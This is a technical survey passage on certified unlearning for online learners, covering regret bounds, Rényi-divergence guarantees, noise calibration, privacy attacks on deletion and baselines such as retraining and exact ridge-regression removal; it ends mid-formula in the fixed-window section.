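# Certified unlearning in online learning: guarantees, regret bounds, and memory and compute costs

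## Online learning, regret and deletion requests

In online learning, data arrive one item at a time, and the learner updates its model after each item instead of training once on a finished dataset. Certified unlearning requires the learner to behave, after a request to delete an item, almost as if that item had never arrived, with a proof that bounds any remaining difference. The motive is largely legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, "Right to erasure", requires whoever controls personal data to erase them without undue delay when any of several listed grounds applies.

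### The online game

The theory treats online learning as a game over T rounds. A model is a vector w of d parameters, which the learner picks from some allowed set. In round t, the learner commits to a model wₜ. It then sees a loss function fₜ, which assigns every possible model a penalty on the new item, incurs the loss fₜ(wₜ), and updates to wₜ₊₁. The items may be independent draws from one distribution, or an adversary may pick them to increase the learner's loss. If every loss function is convex, meaning it never curves downwards, the game is called online convex optimization.

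*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) starts with a simple guessing game. In each round t, an adversary picks a number yₜ between 0 and 1, the learner guesses wₜ, and the learner's loss is the squared difference (wₜ − yₜ)².

Total loss is a poor score for this game, because some streams are harder than others. The usual score is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight:

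Regret = Σₜ fₜ(wₜ) − min over v of Σₜ fₜ(v)

A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, since its average loss then approaches that of the best fixed model. Suppose the numbers are 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the learner first guesses 0.5, then guesses the mean of the numbers seen so far. Its guesses are 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, with a total squared loss of 0.61. The best fixed guess is the overall mean, 0.6, with a total loss of 0.30, so the regret is 0.31. Orabona proves that the regret of this strategy never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T, whatever numbers the adversary chooses.

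The strategy plays whichever model would have been best on the past rounds, and it can perform very badly for other losses. Orabona's counterexample uses linear losses on the interval from −1 to 1, with a slope of −0.5 in the first round and then +1 and −1 in turn. From the second round on, the strategy alternates between the two ends of the interval, always choosing the wrong one, and loses 1 per round, while the fixed model 0 loses nothing.

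### Online gradient descent

Online gradient descent (OGD) moves more cautiously. It takes one step against the gradient of the newest loss:

wₜ₊₁ = Π(wₜ − ηₜ ∇fₜ(wₜ))

The gradient ∇fₜ(wₜ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ηₜ is the step size. If the step leaves the allowed set, the projection Π returns the nearest allowed model. The learner keeps the new model and can discard the item.

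Its regret depends on two constants. D is the largest distance between two allowed models. L, the Lipschitz constant, bounds the length of the gradient, so moving the model by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr. With a fixed step size η, the learner's excess loss over a fixed model v in one round is at most the drop in its squared distance to v, divided by 2η, plus ηL²/2. Over all the rounds those drops cannot add up to more than D², which gives

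Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2

A small step size η increases the left-hand term because the learner follows the data too slowly, while a large one increases the right-hand term. The bound is smallest at η = D/(L√T), where it equals DL√T, but this choice requires knowing T in advance. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) removes this requirement with shrinking steps ηₜ = D/(L√t), which guarantee regret of at most (3/2)DL√T for every T. In the worst case, every algorithm has regret of at least order DL√T, even when the losses come from a fixed distribution.

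### Curvature and logarithmic regret

Lower regret is possible when the losses curve upwards everywhere. In one dimension, curvature is the second derivative; for d parameters, it is given by the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives. A loss is μ-strongly convex if its curvature is at least μ in every direction, and β-smooth if its curvature is at most β in every direction. The condition number is β/μ, though Hazan's textbook defines it as μ/β.

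For example, the loss f(w) = (xw − y)² is the squared error of predicting y from a single feature x. Its gradient is 2x(xw − y) and its Hessian is a single number, 2x². If x always lies between 0.5 and 1, the curvature lies between 0.5 and 2, so μ = 0.5, β = 2 and the condition number is 4. If w and y also stay between 0 and 1, the gradient never exceeds 2 in size, so L = 2. With more than one parameter, the loss on a single item is flat in every direction that leaves the prediction unchanged, so μ = 0. Adding a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² on the size of the parameters restores strong convexity, and Orabona does this for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no prediction.

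For μ-strongly convex losses, OGD with steps 1/(μt) has regret of at most

(L²/2μ)(1 + ln T)

The curvature contributes a term that exactly cancels the regret that shrinking the steps so fast would otherwise add to the bound. In the guessing game, μ and L are both 2, so the bound is 1 + ln T. After a million rounds this is about 15, compared with 3,000 for the shrinking-step bound that assumes only convexity. The order (log T)/μ is again the best possible.

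Orabona warns, however, that the comparison can reverse when μ is very small. With D = 1, L = 2 and μ = 0.001, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two only after more than a hundred million rounds. A weak penalty added just to satisfy a theorem may therefore help very little. Smoothness does not improve the rate of regret, but it matters for deletion because it helps keep an update from moving two nearby models further apart.

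### Why a stream makes deletion hard

In the guessing game the step 1/(μt) is 1/(2t), so the OGD update is wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (wₜ − yₜ)/t, which is the running mean. With the same five numbers, the learner's models after each round are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Now the person behind the second number, 0.8, asks for its deletion after round 5. We write u for the round in which the item arrived and τ for the round of the deletion, so here u = 2 and τ = 5. If the learner had averaged only the other numbers, its models would have been 0.2, 0.2, 0.35, 0.53 and 0.55, so the item changed every model from round 2 onwards.

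Deleting a number from a mean is easy. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula in which the learner keeps the mean and the count, subtracts the deleted number's share from the mean, and rescales. In this example, the result is (5/4)(0.6 − 0.8/5) = 0.55, which is exact and doesn't require the other four numbers. The formula works because each number's contribution to a sum is independent of the others. This is not true of OGD on a general loss, because the learner computes each gradient at its current model, which depends on all earlier items. Without the deleted item, every later gradient would have been different too.

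Reversing the step that the item caused fails even in this toy case. The 0.8 pushed the model up by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. Subtracting 0.3 from the final model gives 0.3, which is far too low, because the later updates had already undone most of the push. An OGD learner that skips round 2 and leaves its other step sizes alone ends at 0.48, so only 0.12 of the original 0.3 survives to round 5. (How fast an item's influence fades depends on the losses and the steps, and some deletion methods rely on it.)

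The 0.48 also differs from the plain mean of 0.55, because taking the mean renumbers the remaining items and in effect makes the steps on them larger. Both are reasonable readings of "as if the item had never arrived", so a guarantee has to specify which one it uses. Below, the reference run is the same algorithm on the same stream with the deleted items skipped, and the residual is the distance left between the learner's model and the reference run's model. In this example, a learner that ignores the request has a residual of 0.12.

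Replaying the stream from round u would bring the residual to zero, but only a learner that has kept the stream can do that. OGD doesn't need to keep it, and Sekhari and colleagues point out that regulations may restrict how long a learner can store raw personal data. In their toy example, a learner trains on four data points, keeps the model and a small summary, and erases the dataset. Anyone requesting deletion supplies the data point again. Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal (2025), in *Online Learning and Unlearning*, study streams in which deletion requests arrive between updates. They note that an OGD learner's current model still encodes past data. They require, roughly, that the learner's outputs after a deletion be hard to tell from those of the reference run.

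### Closeness of distributions

Anyone who knows the two candidate values and sees 0.60 instead of 0.48 can tell which run produced it. The same is true for any deterministic learner whose residual is not zero. Deletion methods therefore add random noise to the model, and the guarantee compares probability distributions. Let P be the distribution of the learner's noisy model after the deletion, and Q the distribution of the reference run's model with the same noise.

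One standard measure of closeness has two parameters, ε and δ. It requires, for every set A of possible outputs,

P(A) ≤ e^ε Q(A) + δ and Q(A) ≤ e^ε P(A) + δ

The inequality comes from differential privacy, which requires it for any two datasets that differ in one person's record. Sekhari and colleagues adapted it to unlearning. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, an outcome that has a 1% chance in the reference run has at most about a 1.65% chance in the learner's run, so an observer who sees it learns little about whether the deleted item was ever in the data. The δ allows for rare outputs on which the ratio is worse. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, objects that a single (ε, δ) statement does not distinguish between a slightly weaker guarantee in those rare cases and complete exposure of the secret.

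His alternative is a bound on the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α], with α > 1

E_Q denotes the average over outputs drawn from Q. The divergence is zero when the distributions coincide. A larger α gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q, and as α goes to infinity the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio of P's probability to Q's. If the divergence is at most ρ at some order α, then the (ε, δ) inequality holds with ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), for any δ between 0 and 1. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which studies learning which of several options has the highest average reward, uses the (ε, δ) form. Hu and colleagues use Rényi divergence, as does *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026), which studies deletion with access only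 to the current model and the items to remove.

Rényi bounds have two properties that are useful for streaming data. First, further processing cannot increase the divergence. If the learner adds noise in round τ and both runs then make the same updates on the same new items, their later models stay at least as close. Second, when a learner makes several noisy releases, the bounds at the same α add up.

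### Hiding a residual with Gaussian noise

The learner usually adds Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each parameter from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With one parameter and a residual of r, P and Q are bell curves of equal width whose centres are r apart. Mironov computes their Rényi divergence as αr²/(2σ²), which for a given α depends only on the ratio of r to σ. The same formula holds for d parameters, with r as the Euclidean distance, because the noise is independent across parameters. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), which develops the theory in a proof assistant, extends the mechanism to d parameters in this way.

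How much noise does that mean in practice? Take the target ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 again. The classical rule, which Balle and Wang (2018) restate in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, holds for ε below 1:

σ = r √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε ≈ 9.7r

Using Rényi divergence requires almost the same amount of noise. With σ = 9.7r and α = 47.5, the divergence is about 0.25 and the conversion adds another 0.25, giving the required 0.5. Both routes add somewhat more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang also derive a condition that is exact for Gaussian noise. Solving it numerically for this target gives σ ≈ 7.0r, so the variance is a little over half that of the classical rule.

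Even so, the noise has to be several times larger than the residual it hides. The residual of 0.12 in the running example needs a σ of 0.84, which would make the model useless because all the guesses lie between 0 and 1. A residual of 0.001 needs a σ of only 0.007, which hardly affects the model. Much of the work in certified unlearning therefore goes into making the residual small before adding noise, and into proving that it is small. A learner without the reference run needs this proof because it cannot measure the residual r and has to set σ from an upper bound. If the bound is too high, the guarantee still holds, but the extra noise reduces accuracy.

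The noise is added to every parameter, so it typically moves the whole model by about σ√d, which grows with the number of parameters d. With a thousand parameters and the exact calibration, a residual error of 0.001 requires noise that moves the model by about 0.22, more than two hundred times the error it masks.

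## Deciding what the guarantee must cover

Noise calculated for a single residual protects one published model. An online learner publishes a new model every round, may hold data that it never publishes, and may receive more deletion requests later. A certificate must therefore specify which outputs it covers, who may choose the deletion requests, and what the learner may read when it deletes data.

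### One output or all later outputs

A weak guarantee requires only that each model published from round τ onwards, considered separately, be close in distribution to the corresponding model of the reference run. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) proves that this is not enough. For any ε above zero, the paper constructs a learner that meets the (ε, 0) condition at every release, yet an observer who sees enough later releases can identify the deleted item.

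A simple learner of this kind secretly keeps one yes-or-no fact about the deleted person. It attaches a coin flip to every model. The flip matches the fact 60% of the time, whereas the coin in the reference run is fair. For each flip, the probability ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, well within the ε = 0.5 limits of about 1.65 and 0.61. But the majority of 101 flips matches the fact about 98% of the time. A bound on the whole sequence would rule this learner out, because the divergences of independent flips add up. At order α = 2, the Rényi divergence is 0.04 for one flip and about 4 for 101 flips.

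### The online learner-unlearner definition

Hu and colleagues state their bound for sequences of outputs. Suppose there are k deletions, and the i-th request arrives in round τᵢ and removes the item that arrived in round uᵢ. We number each output by the round it follows, so output τᵢ is the first model published after deletion i.

The reference stream contains a skip element, written ⊥, in place of each deleted item. The learner leaves its model unchanged at ⊥ and ignores ⊥ in all later updates. The remaining items keep their round numbers, and therefore their step sizes, so the reference model in the running example is 0.48 rather than 0.55.

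The reference run has nothing to delete, but it adds noise in the same rounds as the learner. Without that noise, its output would be a single point, and no Gaussian distribution is close to a single point.

Now divide the rounds after the first deletion into intervals, with interval i running from τᵢ to τᵢ₊₁ − 1. Let Pᵢ be the joint distribution of all the learner's outputs in interval i, and Qᵢ that of the reference run that skips items u₁ to uᵢ. The definition requires, for every i,

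D_α(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ) ≤ ρ

In the 2025 text, i runs only from 1 to k − 1. This range omits the interval after the last deletion and imposes no condition when there is only one deletion. The text's explanation that a deleted item stays protected forever requires including i = k, with the last interval ending at round T.

Separate intervals protect a deleted item permanently because every comparison from its deletion onwards is with a run that never saw it. If deletions occur in rounds 10, 20 and 30, the reference run lacks the first deleted item in rounds 10 to 19, the first two in rounds 20 to 29, and all three from round 30.

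An observer who combines outputs from several intervals might still learn more than ρ allows, as with the coin flips. This cannot happen with an OGD learner that carries forward only its published model, provided the requests are fixed in advance. Everything this learner outputs after round τ₁ is computed from that round's noisy model, later items, and fresh noise. The later items and fresh noise do not depend on the first deleted item, so the divergence cannot grow.

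The definition has other limits. Hu and colleagues treat the rounds uᵢ and τᵢ as public, because the size of the noise depends on them, so the certificate hides what the item was but not the fact that someone withdrew it. Rényi divergence is also asymmetric, and a bound in this order gives only the inequality P(A) ≤ e^ε Q(A) + δ. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that this is the direction that matters, because an observer should never get strong evidence that the learner failed to retrain, while strong evidence that it did retrain is harmless. Finally, a learner that always publishes the same untrained model satisfies the definition, since its reference run does the same, so a regret bound is needed to exclude it.

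### Outputs published before the deletion

The guarantee starts at τ₁, so it doesn't cover anything the learner published earlier. In the running example, the models after rounds 1 and 2 are 0.2 and 0.5. Anyone who sees both models and knows the update rule can recover the number used in round 2, 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8, before its owner requests deletion.

An observer who missed those rounds can still recover the number when it is deleted. The mean of the five numbers is 0.6, and after exact removal the mean of the other four is 0.55, so the deleted number is 5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.55 = 0.8. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends this subtraction to linear regression. There, the change in the parameters, multiplied by a matrix of sums of products of the features, is a multiple of the deleted person's feature vector. The attacker estimates the matrix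 from public data and finds the scale from a feature that equals 1 for everyone. On US census income data, the reconstructions were nearly perfect even though the model owner had fully retrained the model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested an attack that only requires querying a classifier. The attacker first trains imitation models on other data and retrains them with items removed, to learn how a removal changes a model's outputs. The attacker then queries the real classifier for a chosen item's class probabilities before the deletion and after full retraining, and guesses whether that item was the one removed. They measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen deleted item above one that was never in the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

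| Classifier and dataset | AUC with the original model only | AUC with both models |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, Adult | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.496 | 0.511 |

In the first two rows, the attacker learned nothing from the original model alone, so the deletion itself created the exposure. The last row shows that this doesn't happen with every model. In the test closest to a stream, Chen and colleagues added ten new items while deleting ten, and the AUC was 0.940, against 0.972 for deletion without additions. They retrained from scratch, so the experiment does not measure an OGD learner. The attack also weakens when many other deletions fall between the attacker's two queries.

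Deletion also affects people whose data remains. Chen and colleagues found an attack AUC below 0.6 for retained items, while *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) targets these items and found that combining the original and unlearned models worked better than using either alone.

These attacks work even against exact retraining, so a deletion method can't prevent them by matching the reference run more closely. Chourasia and Shah put them outside the right to be forgotten because they rely on information published before the deletion request. That reading of the law is defensible, but it doesn't help someone whose record an attacker has reconstructed. Protection has to start before the request, by limiting what each model reveals about any item. When Chen and colleagues trained logistic regression with differential privacy, the attack's AUC fell from about 0.97 to about 0.5, though they warn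 that the added noise reduces the model's accuracy.

### The published model or the whole state

When plain OGD sets its steps by the round number, it keeps only its current model and that public number, so protecting the model protects the whole state. Other learners keep more, so protecting the model alone may not be enough. Suppose a learner keeps a running mean and a count, and the guarantee renumbers the remaining items after a deletion. Removing 0.8 correctly changes the mean to 0.55, but the learner leaves the count at 5 instead of lowering it to 4. Its mean matches the reference run's at the deletion, but if the next number is 0.9, its mean becomes 0.608 and the reference run's becomes 0.62.

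Seth Neel and colleagues drew this distinction in 2020. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), they call a method perfect if its certificate covers the full internal state and imperfect if it covers only the outputs. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes their "secret state" design, in which the learner keeps an unperturbed model and adds noise only to the copy it publishes, so the noise doesn't affect later updates. However, anyone who obtains the internal model sees the full residual, and the hidden state can keep influencing successive releases. Chourasia and Shah therefore require the learner to publish exactly what it carries forward and to keep no other state that depends on the data.

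Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, defines a state-level guarantee for online L-BFGS. This learner chooses the direction of its next step using a few stored curvature pairs, each a past change in the model with the matching change in the gradient. Its state consists of the parameters and the stored pairs, and the target is the state that the same learner would have reached on the edited stream. Stewart grants an (ε, δ + ν) certificate if the corrected state lies within r of that target with probability at least 1 − ν and the Gaussian noise is at least as large as the classical rule requires for that r.

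The rule now applies to a longer vector, and it is valid only if r is the Euclidean distance over the whole vector and noise is added to every entry, including the curvature pairs. Stewart, however, describes adding the noise to the parameters. If the pairs differ from those of the reference run and have no noise, anyone who inspects the state can tell the two runs apart with certainty. The certificate would then hold at most for the parameters published at that moment. Later parameters depend on the pairs, and in Stewart's experiments on simulated streams, correcting the parameters alone did not reliably return the learner to its reference run.

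### Who chooses the requests

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, imagine a user, Alice, who tries a language model and sees no reason to request deletion. Several updates later, the model starts repeating her personal information, so she asks for her data to be deleted. Her request is adaptive, meaning it depends on what the learner has published. Non-adaptive requests are fixed before the interaction starts. Cianfarani and Cohen note that non-adaptive definitions remain popular, although people like Alice are an obvious reason for a right to deletion.

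Gupta and colleagues show that a guarantee proved for fixed deletion requests can fail when requests depend on the learner's predictions. Their example has two copies of every labelled point. The learner splits the data at random into three parts, builds a lookup table of labels from each, and predicts by majority vote. It labels a point correctly when the point's two copies land in different parts, which happens about two-thirds of the time. To delete a point, the learner removes it from its table, which matches retraining exactly if requests are fixed in advance. But suppose a requester sees the predictions and deletes every point the learner gets right. Both copies of each remaining point are then in the same part, so the learner gets all of them wrong. Retraining would draw a new random split and again get about two-thirds right.

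The example fails because the requests carry information about the learner's earlier random choices. Gupta and colleagues point out that deterministic methods, and methods that draw their randomness only after the request, avoid this problem. An OGD learner that adds fresh noise meets the second condition at its first deletion. At the second deletion, its model still contains the noise from the first, and the requester may have reacted to that noise, so a proof for fixed requests does not automatically apply. Hu and colleagues assume an adversary who fixes every loss in advance, and their theorems take the deletion schedule as given.

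Gupta and colleagues also give a general method for extending a non-adaptive guarantee to adaptive requests, with weaker parameters. It works if the outputs are differentially private with respect to the learner's internal random numbers, not the data. They concede that the resulting parameters are not useful in most realistic settings.

Chourasia and Shah argue that even perfect retraining can reveal information about a deleted item. Suppose a learner publishes the sum of its data, which are either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. In the first case, the published sum is −1, and retraining after the deletions gives 2. In the second, the sum is 1, and retraining gives −2. Someone who sees only the final model, and knows how people react, can tell whether a deleted number was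 −1 or 1, because the other people's decisions depended on a sum that included it.

They address this by limiting what the outputs reveal about everyone, including those who stay. If deletion has a Rényi bound of ρ for fixed requests, and each output is differentially private for the remaining items with a bound of ρ′ at the same order, then the bound against a requester who saw j earlier outputs is ρ + jρ′. This bound uses their own definition of deletion, which replaces the reference run with any random output that does not depend on the deleted item. In a stream, the deleted item can also leak through new items, because these can depend on what the learner published before the deletion. The two runs then no longer receive the same later items, so the argument about further processing no longer holds.

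### What the deletion step may read

Certificates with the same ρ can require very different access to data. Hu and colleagues' passive method only adds noise to the OGD model. It calculates the noise from the rounds u and τ and a few constants known in advance, so it needs neither the deleted item nor the old stream. Their active method takes gradient steps on all the earlier losses, so it has to store them. The method in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* stores one vector for every training item, while Sekhari and colleagues' method stores a small summary and requires the person requesting deletion to supply the item again. Forget-only deletion, which uses only the current model and the items to remove, is impossible for some learning tasks unless the model memorizes enough.

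The stored data that the deletion step reads may be personal data. A certificate for the published models can hold even if the deleted item or a vector computed from it is still on disk, so the learner has to erase those as well.

### Regret when the best model changes

After a deletion, comparing the learner with a model fitted to the deleted item makes little sense. Hu and colleagues therefore let the comparator change. Let vᵢ be the model that minimizes the sum of all T losses except those of the first i deleted items. With τ₀ = 0 and τₖ₊₁ = T,

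Regret = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ Σₜ [fₜ(wₜ) − fₜ(vᵢ)], where t runs from τᵢ + 1 to τᵢ₊₁

In one run of the guessing game, the numbers are 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The learner first guesses 0.5 and then follows OGD with steps 1/(2t). It deletes the 0.8 after round 5 and the 0.9 after round 6, each time moving exactly to the reference run and adding no noise. It guesses 0.48 in round 6 and 0.35 in round 7. The best fixed guess is initially the mean of all seven numbers, then the mean of the remaining six after the first deletion and of the remaining five after the second.

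| Rounds | Comparator vᵢ | Learner's loss | Comparator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.50 | 0.6100 | 0.3500 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.0324 | 0.0225 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.0225 | 0.0256 |

The learner's losses total 0.665 and the comparator's total 0.398, so the regret is 0.267. Against the fixed guess 0.5, it would be 0.185. The losses on 0.8 and 0.9 still count because the learner faced those numbers before anyone withdrew them. In round 7 the learner has a lower loss than its comparator, which is possible because v₂ is the best guess for the five remaining numbers together, not for that round alone.

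If the learner kept its model at 0.6 after round 5 and added noise with σ = 0.84 to hide the residual of 0.12, the noise would add about 0.71 to its expected loss in round 6 alone, more than its total loss in the table.

In a long stream with μ-strongly convex losses, the choice of comparator matters little. Deleting k losses, each with a gradient of at most L, moves the best model by at most kL/(μ(T − k)). Each round's comparator loss changes by at most L times that distance, so the total change is at most about kL²/μ when k is much smaller than T. This argument fails without curvature. For example, if linear losses on [−1, 1] have slopes summing to 0.5, the best model is −1, and deleting one loss of slope 1 moves it to +1. For losses that are only convex, Hu and colleagues therefore assume that the summed losses grow at least quadratically away from their minimum.

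### Questions to ask of a certificate

- Does the reference run skip deleted items or renumber the rest, and does it receive the same noise?
- Does the bound apply to one output, to all later outputs jointly, or to everything the learner stores?
- Does it cover the interval after the last deletion, and what can an observer learn by combining intervals?
- Who has seen the models from before the deletion?
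- May requests, or new items, depend on earlier outputs?
- What does the deletion step read, and does the learner erase the item there too?
- Which comparator does the regret bound use, and does it include the cost of the noise?
- Does "online" describe the data or only the requests? Suriyakumar and Wilson, for example, use it for requests that arrive over time at a model that already minimizes its total training loss.

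## Simple procedures to compare against: retraining, restarting, exact removal and differential privacy

The assumptions a new deletion method makes are justified only if it beats the simple alternatives. The table compares five of these by order of growth, ignoring constants and treating the privacy level ε as fixed. Where it gives two regrets, the first is for strongly convex losses and the second is for losses that are only convex. The symbol s is the number of items in a fixed window.

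| Procedure | Regret | Numbers stored | Work per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | log T or √T | dT | up to T gradient steps |
| Restarting | k log T or √(kT) | d | none |
| Exact removal, ridge regression | d log T | d² | d² |
| Fixed window, linear regression | T√(d/s) | ds + d² | d², in every round |
| Private learner | dk log^2.5 T or d^¼ √(kT) | d log T | none |

### Retraining from the stored stream

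To retrain, the learner goes back to the model it had before the deleted item and repeats every later update with its original step size. In the running example, it returns to 0.2, its model after round 1, skips the 0.8, and reaches 0.30, 0.45 and 0.48 after rounds 3, 4 and 5. This is the reference run itself, so the residual is zero and the learner adds no noise.

Retraining requires the learner to store its past data and spend time replaying it. A million items with a thousand features each take 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while the OGD model takes 4 kilobytes. A learner that hasn't kept its old models must replay from the first round after each deletion. If a thousand deletions arrive evenly over a million rounds, the replays add up to about 500 million gradient steps, 500 times as many as learning took. Saving every intermediate model avoids replaying the rounds before u, the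 round when the deleted item arrived. But it doubles the storage, and the learner must overwrite every model saved since round u because the deleted item influenced it.

Hu and colleagues assign retraining the ordinary OGD regret, of order log T or √T. The comparison slightly favors retraining because it leaves out the regret added when the comparator changes after each deletion, although they include this regret for their own methods.

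### Restarting after each deletion

The learner can instead restart, discarding its model and resetting its step sizes. It then needs no stored data and no bound on a residual. Its divergence from the reference run is exactly zero, but only because the reference run restarts in the same round, so both runs also lose what they learned from everyone else's data.

With k deletions, the stream falls into at most k + 1 segments, each a fresh run of OGD. For strongly convex losses, the regret bounds of the segments add up to at most

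(L²/2μ)(k + 1)(1 + ln(T/(k + 1)))

This agrees with the k log T that Hu and colleagues list. For convex losses they list k√T, which is too pessimistic. A segment of Tᵢ rounds has regret of at most (3/2)DL√Tᵢ, and the sum of these terms is largest when all segments have the same length, which gives

(3/2)DL√((k + 1)T)

With 99 deletions in a million rounds, restarting multiplies the convex bound by 10 and the strongly convex bound by about 69. Both bounds hold without an extra assumption about the changing comparator, because OGD's guarantee within a segment holds against every fixed model.

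Hu and colleagues write that their methods, including one that simply adds noise to the OGD model, beat restarting by a factor of k. However, their bound for adding noise under strong convexity includes a term 2k² for the changing comparator. With a million rounds and the same constants for both methods, this bound exceeds the restart bound from the seventh deletion on, before counting any noise. The comparator argument in the previous section replaces the 2k² term with one of order k, which removes this problem.

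Restarting can also add little regret when the learner has little useful progress to discard. In the seven-number example, the learner returns to its first guess of 0.5 after each of the deletions that follow rounds 5 and 6. The next two numbers are 0.3 and 0.2, so it loses 0.04 in round 6 and 0.09 in round 7. Retraining guesses 0.48 and then 0.35, and loses 0.032 and 0.023. Total regret is 0.267 with retraining and 0.342 with restarting.

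### Exact removal from stored sums

Follow-the-leader, the first strategy in the guessing game, plays the model that would have been best on the past rounds. This model depends only on which losses are in the sum, not on their order or any earlier model. To delete an item, the learner drops its loss and minimizes again, which gives exactly the reference run's model. The result is the same whether the reference run skips the deleted round or renumbers the remaining rounds.

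For ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ‖w‖² on the parameters, the learner can do this without the old data. Each item is a feature vector x with a target y, and the model minimizes the penalty plus the sum of (xᵀw − y)². Two sums determine it:

A = λI + Σ xxᵀ, b = Σ yx, w = A⁻¹b

Deleting an item subtracts xxᵀ from A and yx from b. Inverting the new matrix from scratch would take on the order of d³ operations. A rank-one formula updates the stored inverse in about d²:

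A⁻¹ becomes A⁻¹ + (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ/(1 − h), with h = xᵀA⁻¹x

w becomes w − A⁻¹x (y − xᵀw)/(1 − h)

The number h is the item's leverage, which measures how strongly the fit depends on that item. It is at most ‖x‖²/(λ + ‖x‖²), which is below 1, so the formula never divides by zero. However, a tiny λ can bring 1 − h close enough to zero for rounding errors to matter.

Take λ = 1 and three items in two dimensions: features (1, 0) with target 1, then (1, 1) with target 2, then (0, 1) with target 2. The sums and the model are

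A = [3 1; 1 3], b = (3, 4), A⁻¹ = [0.375 −0.125; −0.125 0.375], w = (0.625, 1.125)

Now suppose we remove the second item. For x = (1, 1), A⁻¹x is (0.25, 0.25) and h is 0.5. The model predicts 1.75 for this item, 0.25 below its target. The correction is (0.25, 0.25) × 0.25/0.5 = (0.125, 0.125), and the new model is (0.5, 1). The inverse becomes [0.5 0; 0 0.5]. Fitting the other two items from scratch gives the same model and inverse.

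The learner stores w and the inverse. The inverse is symmetric, so storing it takes only about d²/2 numbers, which is 2 megabytes with a thousand features and 20 gigabytes with a hundred thousand. Each new item also takes about d² operations, compared with d for a step of OGD. The deletion step also has to receive the right item, since subtracting a wrong one leaves A wrong from then on.

The regret is logarithmic, but with a factor of d. If no prediction misses its target by more than M, the regret against a fixed model v is at most λ‖v‖² + M² Σ hₜ, where hₜ is the leverage of item t on arrival. Each leverage is at most the increase in the logarithm of A's determinant, and *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) uses this to bound such a sum by d log T. (The paper needs the bound for a different purpose, to limit how many labels its learner requests.)

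Few other losses reduce to sums of fixed size. For logistic regression, follow-the-leader has to keep all the items and solve an optimization problem over them in every round. A variant that takes less memory and compute, follow-the-regularized-leader, adds a penalty and replaces each loss with its linear approximation at the current model, so it needs only a running sum of gradients. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) points out that this approximation is enough for a regret bound. However, subtracting a deleted item's gradient from the sum doesn't achieve exact deletion, because the item also influenced the later gradients, as with OGD.

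### The missing lower bound on regret

A learner with unlimited memory and computation can delete data exactly and keep the regret of ordinary online learning, so deletion can increase regret only when memory or computation is limited. In 2025, Hu and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving a lower bound on regret to future work, since such a bound would have to restrict the computation that the deletion step may use. The title of their 2026 journal version includes the phrase "near-optimal regret guarantees", but the 2025 text compares regret with the best possible without deletion, and nobody has shown how much worse a learner with limited resources must do.

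Several 2026 papers prove lower bounds for deletion from a fixed dataset. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) studies mean estimation when up to m of the n items may be deleted. The proof uses many distributions whose means point in different directions. A single permitted deletion request can remove every informative item. The remaining data are then the same for every distribution, so the guarantee requires nearly the same output for all of them, even though their correct answers differ.

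*Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that when one option loses k of its N observations, the error in choosing the best option is at least of order e^−ε √(1/(N − k)). For small ε, this lower bound is mostly due to having fewer observations.

*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) comes closest to the online setting because it limits the deletion step to using the original estimate, the deleted items and a restricted set of retained items. The unavoidable extra error grows with the difference between the deleted and retained data and shrinks with the square root of the number of retained items available. None of these results bounds regret in a stream, so the online question is still open.

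### A fixed window of recent items

Some learners delete data on a schedule rather than on request. Li, Wang and Cheng (2020), in *Online Forgetting Process for Linear Regression Models*, study one that may use only the last s items, as when users let a company use their data for three months. Each round, their least-squares learner makes two rank-one changes to its inverse matrix, one to add the new item and one to remove the oldest.

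They assume that each target equals xᵀw* plus random noise of scale σ, for some true model w*, and they measure regret against w*. Their bound is of order

σζ √(d/s) T

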